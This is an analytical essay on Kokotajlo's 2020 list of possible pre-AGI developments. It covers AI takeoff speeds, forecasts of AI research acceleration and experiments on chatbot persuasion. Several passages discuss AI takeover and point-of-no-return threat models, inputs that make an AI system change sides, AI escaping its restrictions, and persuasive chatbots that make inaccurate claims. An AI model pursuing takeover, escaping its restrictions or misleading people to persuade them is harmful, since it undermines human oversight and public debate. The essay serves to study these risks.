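# Kokotajlo's 2020 list of developments that could precede AGI, and what they imply for AI takeoff

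## The 2020 list: what it contains and how it was made

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020) lists 47 changes that could happen before artificial general intelligence arrives and that could matter for AI safety or policy. AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might develop, published it on its website on 18 June 2020. Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI and became the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. He introduced the list as a fun, speculative brainstorm, but several of its entries overlap with arguments he made at length between 2019 and 2021 about how quickly AI will advance and who will control it.

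Four terms come up throughout those arguments.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do the full range of tasks people do. A report from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, uses a slightly narrower definition that covers only cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's list covers developments that could happen before an *advanced* form of AGI exists, so it can include clumsy or very expensive AGI.

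Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human ability. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts and how much changes along the way, but they measure it from different starting points. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Open Philanthropy's report concentrates on the earlier period when AI is below human level but already has a huge impact. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo prefers to judge takeoff by the conditions that hold as the danger approaches. One of his five conditions is "craziness," the extent to which new technologies and other developments have upset the strategic situation by then. The more they have upset it, the slower the takeoff in his sense.

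A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to take over the world. Kokotajlo's later post *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* notes that the holder might still not take over, because it is too cautious or too ethical to try, or because it tries and has bad luck.

The point of no return is the time after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer do much about it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that it could come years before any visible takeover. In one of his examples, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow their development, even though safety techniques are falling behind. If he is right, a list of things that might happen before AGI could include events that bring about the point of no return.

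### The problem and the method

Kokotajlo thought nearly everyone who reasons about advanced AGI tends to imagine it arriving in a world much like the present one, even though they would admit this is a mistake. One remedy he named is to reason in general terms that will hopefully hold up whatever happens in the meantime. The other is to list specific changes that might happen and check one's reasoning against them. Most of his own work had taken the first approach, so he expected some easy gains from trying the second.

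Kokotajlo gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking other people, searching the web and reading existing lists, including Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies, a collection of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and the projects of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each entry had to be within the realm of plausibility and probably relevant to AI safety or policy strategy. He judged both by guesswork, spent little time on each entry, and leaned towards keeping doubtful ones. He sorted the entries into groups only after collecting them.

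| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to AI | 1–8 | Consolidation of chip manufacturing in a few places; hardware overhang (a stock of computing hardware that could switch to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists) |
| Technical tools | 9–15 | Persuasion tools, which change beliefs or behaviour more reliably than present methods; interpretability tools, which show what an AI system is thinking |
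| Human effectiveness | 16–23 | Deterioration of collective epistemology (the ways in which a society notices problems, discusses them and arrives at the truth); new and powerful forms of addiction; global economic collapse |
| Attitudes toward AGI | 24–28 | A rush into or away from AGI investment; a warning shot (a real and convincing failure of AI alignment, small enough to learn from) |
| Precursors to AGI | 29–36 | Accurate brain scanning; "weak" AGI that can do every human task, but worse than a skilled person; "expensive" AGI that is smarter than anyone but costs too much for wide use |
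| Shifts in the balance of power | 37–47 | A major leak of AI research; a large war; a world government |

Some entries contradict each other, so nobody could expect all 47 to happen. The list includes both the possibility that computing hardware improves at least as fast as Moore's law, the historical trend of steadily denser chips, and the possibility that it stagnates. It also includes hardware overhang and its opposite, and a shift in favour of espionage as well as one in favour of counterespionage. Each entry is a prompt to ask whether a plan would still make sense if the world had changed in that way.

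Each title carries labels for what the change might affect: timelines (how long advanced AI takes to arrive), technical safety (how hard it is to make AI safe, and what research that needs), policy, chaos and miscellaneous. By "chaos" Kokotajlo meant how chaotic the world is, which matters partly because a chaotic world favours flexible plans over plans that depend on specific predictions. The labels are rather loose. In Kokotajlo's numbered version of the list on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, 40 of the 47 entries carry the policy label and ten carry all five. People working on policy therefore have to consider nearly all of the list. Roughly half the entries bear on technical safety, so technical researchers can skip much of it.

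The list has no separate entry for faster AI research, which falls under entry 1, "Advanced science automation and research tools". That entry covers narrow tools that speed up technology in general or in particular fields. When a commenter pointed out that progress in algorithms was missing, Kokotajlo replied that he had considered an entry on new insights accelerating AI but left it out because it was too closely tied to timelines. He agreed that it belonged on the list and promised to add it, but it is still not among the 47 titles. This is a large gap, because much of Kokotajlo's later thinking depends on AI that helps to build better AI.

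### The random-future button

Kokotajlo and Asya Bergal, a colleague at AI Impacts, added a "Generate Future" button to the page. Users gave each entry a probability of happening in a strategically relevant way before advanced AI. The button used these probabilities to choose at random which entries happened, then displayed the resulting possible future. Users could also load preset probabilities, which Kokotajlo described as guesses made in a few seconds each and asked people not to take seriously.

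Drawing developments at random addresses two complaints Kokotajlo had about the way people usually write scenarios. First, they begin with a feature that interests them, such as a slow takeoff, and add details that seem to fit. They therefore invent a past to justify the present they have already chosen, whereas in reality the future follows from the past. Second, he doubted that the brain can produce randomness. Someone might honestly give thirty different events a one in five chance each and then, when asked to imagine "a random future", include whichever ones make a good story. Software can select events without regard to the story they make.

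The button's main flaw is that it treats the entries as independent. Suppose a user gives faster hardware progress and stalled hardware progress a probability of 0.5 each. Independent draws produce both in a quarter of futures, which is contradictory, and neither in another quarter. Kokotajlo suggested redrawing any future that seems silly, or flipping a coin between entries that clash. Either fix removes the contradictions but changes the probabilities. Faster hardware progress appears in a third of futures if the user redraws every future that contains both, and in three eighths if the user flips a coin, instead of the half the user specified.

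Conversely, independent draws too rarely pair entries that tend to occur together. If persuasion tools and a decline in public reasoning each have a probability of 0.2, independent draws include both 4% of the time. Kokotajlo regarded the first as a possible cause of the second, so the right figure is presumably higher, up to a maximum of 20%.

Kokotajlo found the futures he generated "too crazy" and concluded that his probabilities were too high. Perhaps they were, but a long list produces eventful futures even at modest probabilities. If all 47 entries had a probability of 0.2 (again an invented figure), the average future would contain 47 × 0.2 = 9.4 of them, and about one future in 36,000 would contain none. At 0.05 each, the average would still be a little over two, and about nine futures in ten would contain at least one. These averages don't depend on treating the entries as independent.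 Correlation would only spread the results out, giving more futures with few developments and more with many. Someone who finds the typical future absurd can therefore either lower the probabilities or accept that, with so many unlikely developments on the list, at least one odd thing will almost certainly happen.

Kokotajlo also described a second way of using the button that mostly avoids the problem with correlations. The user enters the probability of each change within the next five years, generates a five-year future, revises the probabilities to reflect what happened in it, and repeats. A separate random draw determines whether AGI arrives in a given year. Changes within a five-year step are still drawn independently, but later steps can depend on the results of earlier ones.

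### One generated future, 2020 to 2030

Kokotajlo played the second version once and wrote a story based on the results. For 2020 to 2025, the button selected six developments: dramatically better hardware, prediction tools, a shift in favour of counterespionage, credible commitment mechanisms (technology that lets people bind themselves to promises and threats), deterioration of collective epistemology, and automation of human labour.

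In the story, new chip designs sharply reduce the cost of computing for AI. Tesla finishes its self-driving software in 2021 and gets legal permission to run robo-taxis by 2023, and by 2025 about ten million Americans have lost driving jobs. Markets in which AI systems bet against one another start to change politics, war and project management, and the same techniques make network intrusions easy to spot. Companies use blockchain contracts for deals that a court might not enforce. Most Americans get their news from sites full of propaganda and outrage.

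The dice then gave 2029 as the year of AGI. Kokotajlo adjusted his probabilities and drew again for 2025 to 2030, and nine developments came up. Hardware, prediction tools and counterespionage appeared a second time. The six new ones were science automation and research tools, interpretability tools, consolidation of manufacturing, a shift in public attention to AGI, a change in investment, and new social movements about AI.

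The story continues with a bitter public argument about automation and a strong movement to restrict AI. After a study finds that Teslas are slightly more likely to run over Black or Hispanic people, politicians demand to know why, which gives interpretability research the support it needed. Three corporations in two locations end up making most of the hardware relevant to AGI. Better hardware leads to better research tools, which design better hardware. In 2029 one company gives its tools a list of criteria for AGI and enormous computing power, and they produce a system whose abilities pass straight through the human range. Its rival has only just worked out how to do the same. Because security is good and the two companies share nothing, the first has a four-month lead. The story stops there, and Kokotajlo is unsure what would happen next.

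The exercise is useful because it can lead the writer to scenarios he didn't plan, such as the four-month lead. He arrived at this monopoly on AGI because he had to make two rather dull draws, consolidated manufacturing and good counterespionage, fit together with everything else.

Kokotajlo's own complaints about scenario writing still partly apply here. He used dice to determine which developments occurred, but he decided what form they took. For example, he chose self-driving Teslas for "automation of human labour", which could have taken many other forms. He also knew that AGI would arrive in 2029 when he set the odds for the years before it. This is valid if each number is the probability of a development *given* AGI in 2029, but the thinking involved is close to writing a past that leads up to a known ending, which he was trying to avoid.

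The first half of the story differs greatly from what happened. Far fewer than ten million American driving jobs had disappeared by 2025. Kokotajlo seems to have dropped the idea quickly. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has no self-driving cars, as he pointed out to Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). Computing did not become abundant either. Collier notes that the chip shortage got worse in 2024 and that nearly all the planned new factories ran late. The most striking miss is that the story mentions language software only as a comparison from the years before 2020, because the button did not happen to draw entry 12, on AI that understands human language. By December 2025, about a billion people were using chatbots every week, according to Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*

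None of this is strong evidence against Kokotajlo as a forecaster, since he wrote the story as an exercise, not a forecast. A single random draw would miss most of what happened even if every probability behind it were correct. For *What 2026 Looks Like*, he again worked forward in time, but instead of using dice he wrote his best guess for each year based on the year before. He told Collier that the result came closer to reality than he had expected. He still thinks a fully detailed story will almost certainly be wrong in places, but that writing out the steps is useful because it can show that something one had dismissed makes sense, or that something one believed is incoherent.

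### Will the world look different at all?

The list rests on the premise that the world will be importantly different by the time advanced AGI arrives, which Kokotajlo said almost everyone agrees with. A commenter on the forum version disagreed. By default, they expected the world not to be very different in strategically relevant ways. They thought big changes were possible and worth thinking about, but saw no strong reason to assume them.

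Kokotajlo conceded part of this. He replied that he might have been overconfident, because he was generalising from the people he had talked to, and his bar for calling something strategically relevant was fairly low. The low bar probably matters more, because it means nine developments on the list could happen without changing the world much in the commenter's eyes. The two may have disagreed only about how large a change has to be to count, rather than about the future.

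A better test is whether the changes would alter what it makes sense to do now, and Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) takes up the dispute in those terms. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The article sketches three paths:

- In a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. The institutions that have to deal with superintelligent AI are more or less today's, and the urgent jobs are to get ready to automate safety research and perhaps to prepare a coordinated slowdown.
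- In a *turbocharged economy*, AI systems drive growth in many industries first, making some people extremely rich and many others redundant. By the time anyone can build AGI, AI is a major political issue and different people may be in power. Plans that need serious political will become more realistic, and so does the possibility that governments cannot keep up.
- On the *epistemics first* path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If that goes well, it may become possible to coordinate on a scale that is out of reach today. If it goes badly, people's own AI assistants mislead them.

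The article argues that someone who prepares only for AGI is in effect betting on the silent path. It considers two reasons for doing so. Progress to AGI might be so fast or abrupt that earlier systems have no time to change much. Or effort might matter most on the silent path, since few others would be working on the problem and the background would be fairly predictable.

Forethought finds neither reason compelling. Against the first, it argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems short of AGI should be capable enough to change a good deal, and today's systems already look close to that. It adds that people can adopt a technology very quickly once it is good enough. On the second, Forethought grants that neglect gives extra influence, but argues that the other paths offer opportunities too, and that the measures people propose for the silent path often seem underwhelming.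 In a footnote to the newsletter version, it calls this last point a subjective judgement. Forethought also suspects that the silent path gets too much attention simply because it is easier to picture, which is nearly the same complaint Kokotajlo made in 2020.

Lizka, who wrote the article with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that if the assumption of a normal world is wrong, most preparation for advanced AI could be nearly worthless. The article goes further than Kokotajlo's list by treating the order of events as something people can influence. If better tools for reasoning and coordination would make superintelligence easier to handle, speeding up their development is a safety measure.

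Of the two replies to the 2020 commenter, the one about quick adoption is stronger. A billion weekly chatbot users within about three years of ChatGPT's launch is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI cannot spread before AGI. But wide use need not change the strategic situation, since a billion people can consult chatbots under the same governments and laws. The reply about large jumps is a general observation about past technologies, and AGI might be an exception.

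The silent path also combines two things that can occur separately, a world that has barely changed and an explosion that arrives suddenly. In the future that Kokotajlo's button generated, the world has changed enormously by 2029, with mass unemployment among drivers and a political movement against AI. Yet AGI still surpasses human ability almost at once, and one company has exclusive access to it for four months.

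## Automated science and faster AI research

In the future that Kokotajlo's button generated, one company pulls ahead because its research tools design better hardware, which in turn improves the tools. Entry 1 of the list, on science automation and research tools, has almost none of this detail. In its two sentences, Kokotajlo added to the general idea only that such tools might help produce several other things on the list. He didn't say which parts of research the tools would do or what would hold them back. He came closest to describing a mechanism in entry 12, on software that understands language, where he noted that autocomplete for code, like a phone's for text messages, could multiply programmers' productivity.

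Entry 11 is about theorem provers, programs that find or check mathematical proofs. Kokotajlo thought powerful ones might help with alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) that involves proofs. A proof covers every case its statement describes, while a test covers only the cases someone tried. But someone has to write the statement, and nobody knows how to express a property like honesty as a theorem about an AI system.

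Three other entries describe developments that would affect how quickly people could copy and use a powerful new system. Entry 7 is hardware overhang. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one copy of the system needs ten chips and its owner has a million. The owner could run 100,000 copies on the first day, which would add 100,000 researchers if the system can do AI research. Entry 8 is the opposite case: researchers know how to build the system before the right hardware exists, perhaps because it needs expensive chips made for that one design. The owner then couldn't copy it at once or quickly build a better version. Entry 34 is "expensive" AGI. Kokotajlo thought people might still pay for it in science and technology, where a good idea can be worth a great deal, so it could speed up research even if it were too expensive to change the economy.

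### Economic growth as a measure of takeoff

That possibility fits poorly with the best-known definition of a slow takeoff, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the normal rate, doubling takes 23 years, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

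One reason to use output is that statisticians already measure it. The definition also fits Christiano's argument for expecting a slow takeoff. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world in a year, people will build somewhat worse ones that are already useful enough to raise growth.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, published in December 2020, Kokotajlo replied that economic growth is a delayed effect of AI capability. He compared using economic output to forecast AI with using global temperatures to forecast fossil fuel consumption. The point of no return, after which people can do little to reduce AI risk, would also be an effect of AI capability, but it may require different abilities and follow them after a different delay. He therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who expects it to coincide with faster growth. He thought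 the point of no return was reasonably likely to come first, but accepted that it might come years later.

Kokotajlo had several reasons to expect growth to lag. Speeding up the whole economy means replacing a lot of human work, which requires AI that is cheaper than people. Companies then have to design and test products, build factories and compete with established firms. By contrast, gaining control of a political faction might take only one very clever system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. He also cited European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output only really picked up around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on this analogy, since other historical cases might fit AI better.

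One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answered that faster growth might require automating, say, 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks could easily include enough to cause a point of no return. This is a good reason not to treat growth as a reliable early warning, but it doesn't show that a point of no return would come before the growth.

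His "sonic boom" scenario gives a more specific reason for the lag. Research tools improve one another so quickly that, by the time one generation's products reach the economy, several better generations exist, and at least one of them can cause a point of no return. As an invented example, assume that new products take three years to affect output, the first generation of tools takes twelve months to build, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The first four generations are complete after 22.5 months, more than two years before the first one affects output. If every generation took twelve months, the fourth would arrive at month 48, when the first began to affect output, and people would have much more time to react. The scenario therefore depends on research accelerating as well as on a slow economy.

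Kokotajlo's own five conditions apply to the period leading up to the first potential point of no return. A takeoff is slower to the extent that they hold:

- There are warning shots.
- The AI systems in use are varied, rather than, for example, all being adapted copies of one model.
- Many more people are seriously worried about AI risk.
- Progress is spread across many projects.
- The world has become strange and fast-changing.

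These are much harder to measure than output, but Kokotajlo accepted that difficulty in order to track what matters. The two definitions can also classify the same takeoff differently. In one of his examples, products take years to reach the market, and by the time a dangerous AGI exists, its profitable predecessors have already alarmed everyone. This takeoff is slow by his five marks, yet annual growth later jumps from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. In another, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

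### The research speed-up factor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) expresses the research speed-up that entry 1 left vague as a number, called the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much research progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The comparison is with the same company at the same time, so progress from buying more chips or hiring more people doesn't count.

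In the scenario, the leading company's factor is 1.5 in early 2026. By March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any person, but the factor is only 4 because coding is just one part of research. The authors later added that, when they published, 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and their median dates were somewhat later.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one. Much of the change came from giving less weight to partial automation. The old model had also assumed that a constant twofold speed-up would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever, even though improvements get harder to find. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to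 mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

### How far can bottlenecks hold research back?

If AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, a project that took 100 days takes 20. Research can go at most five times faster, however good the AI becomes at its 80%. The same arithmetic appears in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. If L is the amount of human labour and f is the share of tasks AI can do, people can put L/(1−f) into each remaining task.

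The real limit is probably lower, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In METR's model, research effort is (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ, where C is computing power and the exponents measure how much each input matters. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested an exponent of about 0.55 for labour. At that value, five times the labour with the same computing power makes research only about 2.4 times faster (5^0.55). The model also has a term for diminishing returns, since each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find.

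The reply is that the 80% won't stay fixed, because faster research produces AI that can do more of the research. Going from 80% to 90% doubles the limit on labour from fivefold to tenfold, and going from 98% to 99% doubles it from 50-fold to 100-fold. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the last few tasks that people do better than AI, such as choosing which experiments to run and judging what the results mean. If AI stays poor at those tasks, they will limit how much research can speed up. In METR's model from February, AI does more than 99% of the tasks by late 2032.

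Even full automation might not produce an explosion. One reason, covered in a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, is that researchers can do only so much work in parallel. A million virtual researchers can't finish a series of experiments a million times faster if each experiment depends on the last. In the median result of the AI Futures Project's December model, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before if only research judgement were improving. In 38% of its simulations, each doubling took less time than the last. The bottleneck argument is a good reason to doubt the most extreme speed-ups, but it easily allows research to go two or three times faster.

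### Evidence from programmers and AI companies

The best-controlled studies found the smallest effects. In early 2025, METR took 246 real tasks from 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took about a fifth longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about a fifth faster. A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project notes that METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

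AI companies' own figures are higher. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported coding speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in about seven months. The trend is rough because the first figure is a median from heavy users of its coding tool and the second is an average from a different survey. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, the wording, and how badly people judge their own speed-up.

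Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This would make each researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8) if coding was half of their work, AI sped up nothing else, and research output varies with the square root of the amount of code. With Greenblatt's exponent, research as a whole would then go about 1.8 times faster. If AI writes longer code for the same job, or code that hardly matters, the true speedup is lower.

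For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

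Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly. Still, Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

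*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Bottlenecks may still appear, especially in work that is harder to measure than benchmark tasks.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a research speed-up factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a factor of 1.7 by November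 was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They were right to change their minds, but such a large miss is also a reason to be wary of the new dates.

### Work that is easy to check

Proofs suit AI unusually well because a computer can check every step. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly reports that AI can now often complete very large software engineering jobs if the results are easy to check. AI research contains plenty of such work, but it may take months to find out whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

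Even very good theorem provers (entry 11) would help with only part of alignment. A proof that a program has no memory errors could make it harder for an AI system to escape its restrictions, but it doesn't show what the system is trying to do.

### The economy in late 2026

Faster AI research has not yet produced anything like Christiano's 19% growth, so Kokotajlo was right that AI research can speed up well before the economy does. Other measures may give earlier notice. In 2020 he agreed that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better guide than world output, and their revenue growth has accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around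 me*, prefers to measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in one calendar year. Faster work on AI software is weak evidence of faster progress in those fields.

The gap between research and growth is weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's other claim, that a point of no return could come before growth rises, because products would take time to reach the market whether or not AI was becoming dangerous. Christiano's view also allows research to speed up first, provided that several years of rapid growth follow before the most extreme changes. The sonic boom scenario requires the research speed-up to keep increasing and one of the resulting systems to be capable of causing a point of no return. On the second condition, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic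 risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, although the company had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research.

Christiano has become much more worried. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano said in November 2026 that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz notes that many people remain sceptical. If Christiano is right, there will not be time for the four-year doubling of world output that his definition of a slow takeoff requires.

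## Persuasion tools, prediction tools and public awareness of AI risk

Entry 10 of the list is about persuasion tools, which could do serious damage while being good at only one thing, unlike AI that automates research, which has to be good at many. Kokotajlo considered existing ways of influencing people crude. He thought better tools might steer someone's opinions even if that person reasons carefully and has good evidence. Governments could use such tools to control their populations, companies to control their employees, and a group in a conflict to recruit spies on the other side.

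They could also contribute to entry 16, the deterioration of collective epistemology. The other causes he listed include recommendation algorithms, polarisation, failing institutions, and competition that rewards ideas for spreading easily rather than for being true. He expected this deterioration to affect people who try to influence AI development. If most of them have inaccurate beliefs, the usual strategies will be worse than they could be, and a clear-headed person could do much better than everyone else, although staying clear-headed would also be harder.

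### Why persuasion could improve before AGI

Later in 2020 Kokotajlo published a longer post on persuasion tools, which he labelled as speculation. It describes six kinds:

- *Analysers* apply the methods of advertisers and political campaigns, such as focus groups and tests of rival headlines, to many more kinds of content.
- *Feeders* choose what people see, as news feeds and search engines do. He thought selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news.
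- *Chatbots* attract millions of users by being engaging, and their owners could then retrain them to promote an ideology or a government.
- *Coaches* follow a conversation and tell the user what to say next.
- *Drugs* might make people more suggestible, perhaps just enough for a coach's advice to work.
- *Imperius curses*, named after a spell in the Harry Potter books, are inputs that make an AI system agree to a request or change sides. Someone with a stolen copy of the system could try inputs on it until one worked.

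He expected such tools before AGI mainly because they improve with AI and large-scale data analysis, both of which were advancing rapidly. Persuasion also doesn't require general intelligence, and weak versions of most of the tools already existed. Language models, which he thought would help persuasion most, were improving even faster than the rest of AI. They could also cheaply measure things like a reader's ideology, so developers could train a system to change it. And software can learn from millions of conversations with similar people, far more than a human persuader ever has.

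He also argued that persuasion doesn't have to be perfect to matter. As an invented example, suppose each follower of an idea wins over one new follower before losing interest, so the total stays constant. If better tools raise that figure to 1.1, the idea has 6.7 times as many followers after twenty rounds.

Kokotajlo expected ideologies to use the tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. He predicted a rapid shift to fewer, more powerful ideologies, because larger ones have more money and data and the tools improve with use. If all ideologies had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. When a reader pointed out that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, he agreed that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number.

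That prediction is bolder than the rest of the post. Overall, he expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, leaving collective epistemology somewhat, but not massively, worse. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, and doubted anyone could do much to prevent it.

### A point of no return without a capable agent

Even a moderate decline could matter if it came at the wrong time. In the third example in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but politics has become so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take AI risk seriously. The factions they listen to have better persuasion tools than the people worried about AI because they have more money and data. Alternatively, the people worried about AI fall out with one another or get worse at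 finding the truth. Either way, they can no longer reduce the risk, even though no AI system has its own goals or a plan to take power.

One objection is that people may form more accurate beliefs when every side has powerful tools for making arguments. Kokotajlo thought this possible but unlikely, because two decades of the internet had not had that effect. A commenter replied that a new medium often starts under the control of a few political groups and becomes more truthful as other voices join. Kokotajlo answered that science, business and sports betting tend towards the truth, but religion and politics don't seem to. A plausible reason for the difference is that gamblers lose money when they are wrong, but a voter's mistake about AI policy has almost no effect on that voter, and better arguments on all sides wouldn't change that.

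Another reader objected to the post's subtitle, which asked about "AI takeover without AGI or agency". To this reader, the effects described in the post looked more like some people gaining power over others, or a society becoming worse at handling risks. Kokotajlo admitted that the subtitle was a mistake, but he still thought "takeover" could fit an unusual case in which people use persuasion tools on themselves to become more faithful believers, until software is in effect directing a growing faction. The argument about the point of no return is clearer without the word "takeover".

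*Risks from AI persuasion* notes that persuasive companions, tutors and assistants would probably take several years to spread and change opinions, so they would matter only in a fairly slow takeoff. If AI research accelerates as fast as some forecasters now expect, much of this danger may come too late to affect the outcome.

### What the experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They then compared participants' opinions, measured on a 100-point scale, with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5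 among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

These results support some of Kokotajlo's reasons better than others. He expected tools to find the right approach for a specific target, but giving the models personal information added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence helped more, making them 27% more persuasive than when they were simply told to be persuasive.

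Learning from large numbers of conversations also helped modestly. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. It raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Small groups can run such models cheaply, which counts against the idea that the largest ideologies will always have the best tools. Rich organisations can still collect tens of thousands of conversations more easily, but small groups wouldn't need to collect them if someone published the trained system.

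The more persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions emphasised facts. In the most persuasive settings, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the false claims may not be what persuaded people. One model told to make things up made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive, so the errors may come from making so many claims. If so, developers could perhaps remove the errors and keep most of the persuasive power. That would be good for public debate, but an accurate system can still mislead people by choosing which facts to mention, as Kokotajlo's feeders would.

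Voters' views of well-known politicians are harder to move. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2–3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts this at roughly four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, told Scientific American it was "not a huge effect".

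The researchers found similar effects on voters in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. In a separate test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. People probably have less fixed views on a measure like that than on Trump. The same may be true of most questions about AI policy, which would make people's opinions on them easier to change.

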